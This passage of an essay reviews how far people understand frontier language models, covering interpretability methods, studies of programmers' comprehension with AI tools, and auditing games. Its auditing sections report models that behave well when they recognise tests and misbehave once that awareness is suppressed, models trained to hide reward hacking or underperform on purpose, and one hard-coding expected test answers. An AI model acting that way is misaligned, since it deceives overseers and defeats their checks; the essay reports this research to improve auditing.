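Researchers and engineers have their own incentives. Some participants in Field and colleagues' study thought frontier companies exaggerate what their models can do because they depend on investors. Others said academics who take an intelligence explosion seriously risk looking like cranks. Anthropic's survey wasn't anonymous, and the company acknowledges that staff may have been too positive about Claude. If so, they may also have played down their worries about supervising it.

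Anonymous sources can speak more frankly, but readers can't check what they say. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that several employees of frontier companies thought their executives had lost touch with how severe the safety risks were. This complaint is about the executives' judgement of risk, which could be poor even if they knew every detail of the design.

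### Explaining a zip

People can also be honest but wrong about how much they understand. In experiments published in 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, because many discovered that they couldn't explain what they thought they understood. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

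One cause they suggested is that people confuse what they know with what they could work out if the device were in front of them. An engineer could make a similar mistake with an agent that will explain any file on request. One participant in Anthropic's survey said they used Claude in a way that left them with "full understanding" of what it was doing. That may be true, but Rozenblit and Keil found that people rate their understanding too highly before they try to explain something.

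Their participants weren't experts describing systems they had built, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for engineers. Skilled programmers do misjudge other things about their work, though. Anthropic cites a METR study in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up.

Rozenblit and Keil found a much weaker illusion when they asked about facts, such as the capitals of countries, or about procedures. People quickly find out whether they know a capital when they try to name it. Engineers who debug by hand similarly discover when their understanding of a system is wrong. If an agent finds and fixes the fault for them, they may never have to test that understanding.

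## How much of a trained network has been explained

When Amodei and Altman admitted that they didn't understand their models, they were talking about what the models had learned. Researchers with access to a model's weights can test how far that admission still holds by switching off or altering parts of the model and seeing what changes. They call this work mechanistic interpretability. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. Researchers have explained many individual behaviours, usually only in part, but nobody has explained a whole frontier model.

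### Circuits in GPT-2 and Chinchilla

The best-known early success was with GPT-2 small, a model that was small even in 2022. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how it completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They traced this ability to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Each layer has several heads, which are attention calculations that run side by side.

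Some heads in the circuit detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to turn attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. With only the circuit working normally, the model kept 87% of the difference between its scores for the two names. Wang and colleagues also found backup heads, which did little until the name-copying heads were switched off, then took over the copying. This self-repair makes it harder for researchers to tell which parts matter, because removing an important part can change almost nothing.

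The circuit explains what 26 heads, or 18% of the model's heads, do in one kind of sentence. The same heads may have other functions in other text, so the 18% figure doesn't measure how much of the model has been explained.

A year later, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind tested the same tools on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, over 500 times as many. They studied only how the model produces the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question once it has worked out which answer is right. The tools worked on the larger model, picking out a small set of heads and feed-forward layers, and some of the heads seemed to track an answer's position in the list. But this explanation was only partly right when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

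### Why one neuron rarely has one meaning

An attention head does too many things to be a good unit of explanation, so researchers also looked at neurons. A neuron is one entry in the list of numbers that a feed-forward step produces once it has set the negative ones to zero. Some neurons are easy to interpret. Barez and colleagues recall that in the mid-2010s Karpathy and others found neurons in earlier kinds of language model that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. But most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things.

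The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with others. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three concepts. It can give them three directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

A later layer reads off a concept by multiplying the activations by that concept's direction and adding up the results. If only the first concept is present, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and setting negative values to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are both present, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so both concepts still show up, but at half strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and every reading is 0, so the layer detects none of them. The arrangement works only if few concepts are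 present at a time, and most text mentions very few of the concepts a model has learned.

The first neuron in this example changes whenever any of the three unrelated concepts appears, although the layer as a whole represents each concept quite cleanly. Studying neurons one by one therefore fails for much the same reason as studying weights one by one.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the right explanation, researchers need to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that they train for this purpose on the activations of the first. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, then tries to rebuild x from f:

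f = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Its training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version of x, and ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between them. The matrices W_enc and W_dec and the lists b_enc and b_dec are the autoencoder's own weights. Each fᵢ is the strength of one feature, and the sum of the strengths is the sparsity penalty. Researchers choose the number λ, which sets how much the penalty counts. Each column of W_dec gives one feature's direction. Researchers usually fix its length at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns.

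Suppose using one more feature at strength 2 would reduce the squared error by 3. With λ = 1, the penalty for using it is 2, so using it lowers L. With λ = 2, the penalty is 4, so using it would raise L and the feature stays off after training. When λ is small, too many features are active for a person to read, and raising λ shortens the list but makes the copy of the activations less accurate.

The autoencoder's training objective doesn't measure whether a feature means anything to people. Researchers hope that directions which reconstruct the activations efficiently will also be ones people can name, and they check by reading the passages where each feature is strongest. These passages often share an obvious subject. But Barez and colleagues list several known faults, including features that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when the autoencoder is retrained from a different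 random start. The last fault is a reason to doubt that the features are simply the model's own parts.

This work also takes a lot of computing. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a public set of sparse autoencoders and related tools for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. To make it, the company trained more than a trillion weights, at least 37 times as many as that model has, and stored about 110 petabytes of data. Kimi K3 has roughly a hundred times as many weights as the largest Gemma 3.

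### Attribution graphs

A researcher can see from a list of features which concepts are active, but not how they lead to an answer. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a way to trace those steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

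They used a transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder that predicts a feed-forward step's output from its input, so it can replace that step. In their version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The objective again adds a sparsity penalty to the squared error, but this penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger, so it comes closer to counting active features.

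Replacing all of the model's feed-forward steps with transcoders produces a replacement model made of features that people can try to name. For any one prompt, the researchers then copy the attention shares from the original model and add "error nodes" that correct whatever the transcoders got wrong. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

An attribution graph shows how the features affect each other and the output. If a source feature s has activation a_s, and w_{s→t} is the weight that connects it to a later feature t, the graph has an arrow between them of size

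A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

The total input to t is the sum of the arrows that reach it. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the least important features, typically nine out of ten. This reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows still remain, and researchers group related features by hand.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained a path from Dallas features to Texas features, which led, together with some "capital" features, to the answer, Austin. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model did reason in two steps, but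 that was only part of how it reached the answer.

One surprise was that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme before it writes the line. The researchers had expected it to write one word at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the next line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

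### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Researchers can check features involved in addition much more thoroughly than usual, because they can run the model on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and plot when each feature is active. For 36 + 59, the graph showed two main calculations side by side. One was approximate, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Later features combined the two results to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

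The last-digit feature works like an entry in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this intermediate step and can't go straight from the two numbers to a feature for their sum. Before the threshold, a feature's input is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. Writing it as h(a, b), this means that

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

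A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be positive in both cases on the left, so it would also be positive in at least one of the cases on the right, although those sums are 4 and 6. The model avoids this by first detecting particular combinations of inputs and then merging them.

Experiments on the original model mostly matched the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the rough size of the sum and added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the features for the 9, it answered 91 instead of the 92 expected by the same logic.

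The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text that wasn't about arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for instance, it helped the model predict the year, 1995, which is 1959 plus the volume number. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

They then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The graph for that conversation showed the same features as before carrying out the two parallel calculations. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, and learned to do arithmetic separately. Altman had compared models to people, who can explain themselves when asked. Haiku's explanation was fluent and its arithmetic was correct, but it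 described a different calculation from the one the researchers found.

Even on a task as simple as addition, people misread the features. Ameisen and colleagues labelled the feature for 6 plus 9 as "the sum ends in 5" when they had only ordinary text samples to go on. They found the mistake by plotting every addition problem, which can't be done for all the requests a model might refuse.

### A quarter of the prompts

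Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the published cases successes that show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method works, a trained researcher can spot key steps in under ten minutes and usually gets the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the effort at a few hours for prompts of only tens of words.

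Each of these graphs explains one token of output. At one to two hours per graph, a 1,000-token answer would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, or about six months to a year of full-time work. A researcher might learn nothing useful from most of the graphs. The work would go faster in practice because neighbouring tokens share much of their computation, but it would still be far too slow for checking a model's everyday output.

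The replacement model was only a moderately good copy of the original. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also built one for a small 18-layer research model and ran it without error nodes. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They had left out prompts that were easy for the original or that it got wrong, so the two would probably agree more often on ordinary text.

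Matching outputs also don't prove that the replacement works the way the original does. To test this, the researchers changed the same activations in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (where 1 means identical directions), but the differences grew quickly with each further layer. The replacement is accurate enough to suggest experiments on the original model, but a graph that hasn't been tested by such an experiment is only a hypothesis.

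Sometimes error nodes hide the whole explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, the model refused it. But almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace how the model had recognised the request.

The March 2025 method also copied attention without explaining it. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answered B. The graph showed that features for the right option led to the letter, but not how the model identified 1945 as right. Two years earlier, Lieberum and colleagues had struggled with a related part of multiple-choice answering in Chinchilla. In July 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues) added a way to explain attention in terms of features, which addressed one of the method's largest gaps.

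### Google DeepMind's change of course

By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the field's leading groups, had given up completely reverse-engineering networks as its main goal. The team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would work on practical safety problems instead. Wiblin, introducing an interview with the team's Neel Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

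The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thinks it measured the wrong thing. It tried to lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity without knowing what a lower error would let anyone do, and the error showed no sign of going away. The features often did poorly on practical tasks. For example, the team had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be largely false. The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. It reduced its research on them but released Gemma Scope 2 that December so other groups could continue.

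Its main example of useful work is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic carried out before releasing the model. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, which gave them a direction v for awareness of being tested. They then subtracted some of it from the activations x while the model ran:

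x′ = x − αv

where α sets how much to remove. With this change, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. The audit would have missed this behaviour if the researchers had looked only at the model's answers. They didn't need a circuit for how the model recognises a test, and features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than the simple subtraction.

The 8% is an inexact measure of how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, because the subtraction removed only part of its awareness of being tested. The DeepMind team also warns that it is hard to tell whether a change in behaviour comes from lower awareness or from side effects of altering the activations. Lindsey and colleagues were similarly careful about using attribution graphs in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They wrote that if their method found no problem,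 this would be only weak evidence that there was none, because the method could easily have missed one.

### Judging explanations by their use

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want the whole field to adopt a standard like DeepMind's. They call work actionable if it leads someone to make a decision outside interpretability research that they would not otherwise have made. They judge the work by how precisely it describes the action and how well it shows that the action helps. Much current research does poorly by this standard. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who marked them as not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues also cite a benchmark in which ordinary prompting and further training often controlled models better than methods that use the models' internals.

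Critics fear that this standard will drive out the research most likely to produce real understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that work on internals takes extra effort but has to compete with simpler methods that don't need it, so only the methods that win the comparison survive. One reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. Another commenter, a long-standing sceptic of the field, thought its disappointing results had been "entirely foreseeable".

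The criticism applies well to research that may take decades, but less well to tests that measure understanding directly. The DeepMind team proposes several such tests. A researcher who claims to know why a model deceives someone should be able to predict which small change to the prompt will stop the deception. Investigators can also try to find a flaw that someone planted in a model. A low reconstruction error isn't enough to pass these tests, but researchers can pass them without building a product. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work has value even when nobody can yet act on it.

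They also note that most methods need a model's weights and activations, which companies keep private for many frontier models. No new standard would remove this obstacle. Anthropic made its graph software public in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), but outsiders can use it only on models whose weights they have, which excludes Claude.

### Agents that explain circuits

Where an explanation takes people hours, AI agents may be able to do some of the work. Programs could already find which parts of a model matter for a task, but people still had to work out what those parts did. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents this second task. Other projects, such as *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), use agents to study single features.

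Khan and colleagues tested an AI agent on 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so they could check its explanations against the right ones. The agent received a circuit and some examples of its input and output. For each part, it looked at the activations, proposed a role, wrote an experiment to test that role, and tried again if the experiment refuted it. With the best model, the agent sorted 79% of the parts correctly into five categories. With another, it correctly described the whole circuit's task in 83% of cases.

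These circuits were easier than the one in GPT-2, since they averaged fewer than two parts. One category also covers 72 of the 163 parts, so an agent that always chose it would score 44%. The best model scored 0.59 out of 1 on written descriptions of what each part did. The stronger agents usually formed reasonable hypotheses but tested them badly. For example, GPT-5.4 wrote the best experimental plans, but only 52% of its code ran without an error.

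The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 explain a circuit that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses to add three numbers. It explained eight of the circuit's ten parts correctly. With published circuits, though, an agent may be recalling the answer from its training data. Companies have since released much stronger models, and the faults in planning and coding are the kind that better models tend to fix. Judging whether an agent's experiment tested its explanation will remain a harder problem when there is no answer key.

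### Can explanation catch up?

Amodei has bet that researchers will be able to reliably diagnose advanced models by 2030 to 2035, while Nanda doesn't see a path to deeply and reliably understanding what those models are thinking. Both can cite research results that support their views.

In support of Amodei's view, interpretability tools have kept working as models have grown, and they have become faster. Lindsey and colleagues say that tracing a graph takes far less time than starting a research project from scratch. Transcoders with more features also copied their models more accurately. Larger models may be better organised in some ways. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model, so a researcher who explains how Haiku finds the opposite of "small" in English has also explained much of what it does in French and Chinese.

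More features don't always make a model easier to read. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them, but found none. The features also became more specific as the transcoder got larger. Reducing the error by enlarging the transcoder can therefore leave researchers with more features to group by hand.

The length of a model's output may be a bigger obstacle than its number of weights. The DeepMind team says most methods work poorly on long chains of thought and on agents that use tools over many steps. A graph can show why a model chose one token, but an agent may reach a harmful decision over thousands of tokens and several tool results. Graphs that took less compute to produce would help only if researchers could also tell which of those tokens to examine.

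Explaining every computation is probably unnecessary for safety. A person who wants to know whether a model recognises when it is being tested can ignore how it writes rhymes. But researchers who look only for problems they have already thought of may miss others, so the DeepMind team still values open-ended discovery, though it no longer expects to explain a model completely.

### Concepts with no human counterpart

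Both sides of that disagreement mostly assume that once researchers find a feature, someone will be able to say what it represents. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) questions this. It argues that a model might use "xeno-representations", distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. A researcher might know where such a distinction is in the network, when it is active and what changing it does, and still be unable to say what it means.

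Part of the argument is mathematical. Every human description is a finite string of symbols, so one could in principle number all descriptions 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a model's internal state could take infinitely many values, there would be more ways to divide those states into two groups than there are whole numbers, so some divisions would have no description.

This reasoning shows much less than it may seem to. It applies equally to a thermostat, which responds to a continuously varying temperature but distinguishes only too cold from warm enough. Real models also store numbers with finite precision, so they have an enormous but finite number of states. Pierucci and colleagues agree that only experiments can settle the important question of whether training produces indescribable distinctions that affect what a model does.

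Their point about method is stronger. Researchers usually start from a human concept such as deception or refusal, collect examples of it and look for a matching direction in the activations. This approach finds human concepts well but would seldom find any others, so its many successes don't show that other concepts are rare. Sparse autoencoders don't start from labels, but people still have to name the features afterwards. The parts of the activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct might include unfamiliar concepts, or just familiar ones too rare for it to learn.

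A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, may help measure how much of a network people can describe. It turns activations into a written description, then tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. The closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals, the more information the description captured. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of the activations led to a given description, and that the tool may describe thoughts the model never had.

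Whether a concept has a human counterpart can also depend on what the person examining it knows. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes a small network that researchers had trained to add numbers on a circle, as people do with hours on a clock. The network had learned to turn addition into rotation, using a method from Fourier analysis, the mathematics of waves. The researchers could work this out because they knew the mathematics. Someone who had never studied it might have found the same pattern stable and useful but been unable to name it. People can also learn new concepts, as chess grandmasters did when researchers taught them ideas taken from inside AlphaZero, a chess program that trained by playing against itself.

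## Experiments on people who read code and audit models

Some, but not all, of Anthropic's engineers worry that they are becoming less familiar with their own systems. Researchers can test such worries in small-scale experiments by giving people code or a trained model and measuring what they can do with it.

### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short programs with it. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

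The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, which is about 15% of the available points, though the paper gives the gap as 17%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The typical programmer without AI had run into three errors during the task and had to work out what they meant, while the typical programmer with AI had run into one. The programmers with AI weren't significantly faster, although all of them finished both programs and four of the 26 without AI did not.

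How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin sorted 24 of the 26 people into six groups based on screen recordings.

| What they asked the assistant to do | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Answer questions at first, then write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Find or check errors, again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
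| Write code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Write code and explain it at the same time | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Explain concepts only | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged 33%, and the 12 in the others averaged 69%, roughly the same as the programmers who had no AI. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better programmers. Typing out the assistant's code by hand didn't seem to help, since people who did so scored about the same as those who pasted it.

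The comparison between the two main groups is more reliable than the one between the six small ones. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, so they moved to another recruitment platform and checked the recordings. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and funded Shen's fellowship, describes them as "mostly junior". Programmers without AI scored higher than those with it at every level of experience.

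### Finding errors in your own code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested how well 35 students, academics and professional developers understood programs they were responsible for, which is different from learning a library. Each participant wrote one short Java method by hand and another with a chat model, and read the description of a third method but didn't write it. The researchers then planted four errors in each of the participant's own programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them. They hadn't mentioned this test beforehand, because people who expected it might have studied their code unusually closely.

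Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with AI and 66.9% in code they had never seen. After adjusting for skill, experience and other differences, Oertel and colleagues estimated that finding one error took 32.5 seconds in participants' own code, 41.6 seconds in their AI-assisted code and 87.2 seconds in unfamiliar code. By this measure, people understood their AI-assisted code much better than unfamiliar code and only somewhat worse than code they had written themselves.

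AI also saved participants time overall, but they missed more errors. Writing took about 14 and a half minutes with the model and nearly 25 without it, while the later search for errors took only half a minute longer in the AI-assisted code. Memory may explain part of the difference in errors missed, since participants said they had remembered the original line for 59% of the errors they found in handwritten code, compared with 34% in AI-assisted code. They took the test in the same session, so the advantage of having written the code might shrink after a few months.

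Rozenblit and Keil's work on zips suggests that people overrate their understanding. In this study the ratings were fairly informative, since participants who rated their understanding of a program higher also found its errors faster. But 18 of the 33 who gave ratings scored both programs the same. Ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially. One stopped as soon as the tests passed and left the rest for later.

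### Recognising code and predicting what it does

Laboratory engineers mostly use agents that edit files directly. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested one such agent in a study where 54 computer science students built a web version of tic-tac-toe. Some students used the agent. The rest had to write the program themselves, with a chatbot that gave only short, general advice on syntax. The students then answered questions about their code without being able to look through it.

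Agent users who were shown two snippets that did the same thing correctly picked the one in their program 59% of the time, not much better than guessing. Chatbot users were right 96% of the time. Agent users scored 63% and chatbot users 86% when asked what a displayed piece of code was for. But the two groups scored about the same, 74% and 75%, when asked how the game would behave if someone changed a displayed piece.

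That last result matters because predicting the effect of a change is closer to what an engineer needs than recognising a snippet. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that working with an agent teaches people how a program behaves but not what is in it. If the second explanation is right, the 59% figure overstates the loss. But the students were shown the relevant code, and an engineer working in a large codebase would first have to know where to look for it.

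The students then had to add features without the agent, and the groups did about equally well. Agent users started with a better program but understood it less. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the better program raised their scores by about 18 percentage points and the weaker understanding lowered them by about 20, although these estimates rest on correlations. On the comprehension questions, agent users who accepted edits one file at a time scored 78%, compared with 62% for those who let edits through automatically and an average of about 84% for the chatbot group.

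Some experiments have found no loss of understanding from using AI. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), people extending an existing program finished in half the time with GitHub's Copilot and understood the program about as well as without it. The 15 participants were working on other people's code in both cases, so they had no understanding from having written it that they could lose. Oertel and colleagues also cite a study of 21 people by Alakmeh and colleagues, which found no major difference overall, though participants who let AI steer their work struggled when they had to do without it.

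### Would laboratory staff lose as much?

None of these experiments tested staff at a frontier laboratory, and there are reasons to expect different results there. The participants spent an hour or two on small programs they would never see again, and Shen and Tamkin told theirs to work as fast as possible. Engineers who will maintain a system for years have more reason to learn it, although they are often in a hurry too.

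They also have more expertise. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI-style practice went with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had reached the rosters of two elite student contests. Those contests forbid AI and may admit mainly people who had used it to learn, so the result doesn't show that expertise protects people. But Balepur and colleagues found that students who knew more web programming at the start understood their code better with either tool, so experienced engineers probably keep more of their understanding.

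The assistants in these studies were also much weaker than the agents laboratories now use. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to increase the loss because people have less to do. Oertel and colleagues think a stronger model would leave developers with fewer mistakes to fix, and so fewer chances to learn, but might also write code closer to what they expect and therefore easier to follow.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments measuring learning have so far had at most about a thousand participants, while usage records covering millions of AI interactions don't measure learning. A laboratory could collect both usage records and measures of learning from its own staff.

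### Looking for a planted flaw

Auditing games test whether investigators can find out what a model has learned to do. Researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, and teams that don't know what the flaw is try to find it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such games from 2025. In one, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its trainers didn't intend, and trained it to conceal this. Three of four teams found the objective. In the other, Jordan Taylor and colleagues made models that deliberately did badly on tests of ability, and prompting alone was not enough to identify them. Marks's game is good evidence that people can uncover a hidden objective, but it covers one model and four teams, and those teams can't play it again because they now know the answer.

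Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent, which can start fresh each time. They took 14 flaws, such as flattery or a bias towards Russia's interests, and trained each into the open model Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, making 56 models. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each one and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. These games measure how useful the tools are, but not how well people would do with them.

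The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools needed no access to the target's internals. Each used another model to write many varied prompts. One had the target continue plain text outside any conversation (58% success), another had it write the user's next message (53.2%), and the third wrote the start of the target's answer and let the target continue (51.6%).

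Tools that used the activations helped clearly on only one of the four kinds of model, where they averaged 46.9% compared with 40.2% for conversation. On the two kinds with the more thorough training against confessing, they did nearly 4 percentage points worse than conversation. Sparse autoencoders made little difference on average, but they helped with one model that was sceptical of AI regulation. By pointing the agent to features about AI governance, they raised its successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. With two of the prompting tools, the agent succeeded in 15.

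Plain questioning at scale thus beat the internal tools, but this was partly the agent's fault. One flawed model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder found features for the format of programming-contest problems, which was a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A person or a stronger agent might have followed up the clue. Another tool altered the activations to make models more honest, and the success rate fell to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have. Google DeepMind's team had warned about such side effects.

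How researchers plant a flaw affects the result as much as the tools do. With the same 14 flaws, the agent's average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviour would help as much with behaviour that arose naturally. Planted flaws may be easier to find, because narrow training tends to change a small and readable part of the network.

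Auditors at a laboratory don't know whether there is a flaw to find, and nobody tells them whether their guesses are right. But auditors altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations and so found behaviour that ordinary tests had missed and that nobody had deliberately planted. AuditBench is a good reason to try many prompts first, but not a reason to give up on internal tools.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

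Auditors look for behaviour that people can already describe. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess ideas that people didn't have, and tried to teach them. AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For each idea, the researchers looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separated the line AlphaZero chose from a worse line it had considered:

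v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻

where zₜ⁺ stands for the activations t moves into the chosen line and zₜ⁻ for those at the same point in the worse one. The condition had to hold at every step, and the method favoured directions that used few of the network's numbers.

They then filtered the candidates with two tests. An idea had to be teachable, meaning that a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, without having known it before, and apply it to new positions. It also had to be new, meaning that activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its direction better than activations from human games could. The first test removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100.

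The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Nobody told them what the ideas were. They solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the analysis and 24 of 51 afterwards, and each improved. Their results got better on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

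In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put it where a black pawn would advance to attack it, then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. This took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up its queen and still have the better position. That grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this idea before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

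The grandmasters didn't learn other ideas as well. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in the first round but rejected the right move in a later puzzle on the same idea, because Black could reply by trying to hold on to extra material. Grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, which counted as wrong, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

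The scores may also overstate how much the players learned. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's analysis, and the lesson may just have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues reply that players this good look for such moves anyway, but they call the result only a proof of concept.

The AlphaZero study shows that people can probably learn ideas from a network even when nobody has managed to put those ideas into words. The researchers admit that their descriptions may not fully capture the ideas. This partly answers the worry that models may use concepts with no human counterpart, but the study kept only ideas that had already proved teachable to another network, and its students were among the best chess players alive. The grandmasters learned to choose AlphaZero's moves more often, but they did not learn how its weights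 produce those moves.

Frontier laboratories would find this kind of lesson harder to prepare. AlphaZero's search supplied an answer to every puzzle, and chess has a clear measure of who plays better. A researcher studying how a language model decides when to ignore an instruction could collect examples of its decisions, but would have no comparable way to tell which were good.

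## What mathematics says about explaining large networks

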